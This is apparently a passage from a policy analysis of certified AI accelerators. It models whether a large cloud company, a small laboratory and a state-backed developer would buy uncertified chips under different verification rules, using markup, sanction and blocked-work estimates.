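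On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy GPUs and rent them out) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that sells servers in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules would slow honest customers, but said his company would gladly adopt the software if that helped it get approval to sell there. Buyers may accept a restriction more readily when it gives them access to chips they couldn't otherwise have.

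### Three buyers of a certified accelerator

The estimate below applies the decision rule to three buyers of AI chips and expresses every amount as a share of what the buyer would spend on ordinary computing over the chips' life. The inputs are guesses, except those taken from market prices and engineering estimates.

The lowest markup on B300s in April 2026 was about 50%. If uncertified chips carry the same markup over ordinary ones, and chips make up 60% of computing costs, the markup adds 30% to every buyer's computing spending. The other costs vary by buyer.

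| Cost of choosing uncertified chips | Large cloud company | Small laboratory | State-backed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | $10 billion | $1 million | $500 million |
| Markup | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lost support and other drawbacks | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of getting caught | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Loss if caught | 200% | 100% | 20% |
| Expected sanction | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 150% | 45% | 37% |

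The cloud company has huge data centers that inspectors can easily find, and customers who may insist on certified chips. It also depends on NVIDIA, a seller with unusual power. According to Faisal, NVIDIA requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data center is late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to become official partners. A company caught with uncertified chips might get no more certified ones, so its assumed loss is twice its computing budget.

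The laboratory is easier to overlook, but it would still go without technical support, which NVIDIA already refuses to provide for B300 systems that reach prohibited countries. The state-backed developer has its own engineers. Its government protects it from punishment at home, so its small expected sanction consists of foreign penalties.

The benefit of leaving comes from the middle estimates in the earlier penalty table, with two changes. First, a $200,000 proof of the buyer's own software costs the laboratory 20% of its budget but the other two buyers almost nothing, so the penalty for a rule about the code is 35% for the laboratory and 15% for the others. Second, the penalty for a signed license is 3% for most buyers but 13% for the state-backed developer, which sees a 10% chance that a foreign authority will stop issuing licenses and make its computing worthless. The penalty for a rule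 about safe behavior is 50% for every buyer.

Subtracting the costs gives each buyer's net gain from uncertified chips.

| What the chip checks | Large cloud company | Small laboratory | State-backed developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed license | −147% | −42% | −24% |
| A property of the code | −135% | −10% | −22% |
| The safety of the program's behavior | −100% | +5% | +13% |

Only the rule about safe behavior leads any buyer to choose uncertified chips, and the cloud company complies with all three rules. The gains from switching to uncertified chips are small, so they depend on the assumptions. For the laboratory and the state-backed developer, the value of the blocked work matters most. If the rule about safe behavior blocks a quarter of their work instead of half, both prefer certified chips. If it blocks all of their work, the laboratory gains 55% by switching and the state-backed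 developer gains 63%.

If the markup doubles to 100%, both buyers comply with every rule. At the late November markup on B300s, about 450%, uncertified chips would add 270% to a buyer's spending. Even a laboratory that lost all its work would then comply, provided it valued that work at no more than its normal cost.

Some buyers value computing far more than others. A developer willing to pay 5.5 times the normal price for chips values its computing at about 370% of the ordinary budget. If that developer is state-backed and a rule blocks half its work, it loses 185% and gains 148% by leaving. It would also have a slight reason to avoid a signed license, because a 10% chance of losing computing worth 370% is an expected loss of 37%, and the chip's own 3% penalty brings the total to 40%. Buyers who place a high value on each chip can therefore want uncertified hardware even when the check itself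 imposes only a small penalty.

The cloud company's decision depends most on the expected sanction. If its chance of getting caught fell from 50% to 5%, its expected sanction would fall from 100% to 10%. It would then still comply with a rule that blocked half its work, but only by a margin of 10%, and would leave if the rule blocked all of it.

An exemption for existing chips would also change the laboratory's choice. A laboratory that already owned enough exempt chips would pay no markup and risk no sanction. If it lost 10% to their age and lack of support, it would gain 25% by keeping them under the rule about its code, whereas it would lose 10% by buying uncertified chips illegally.
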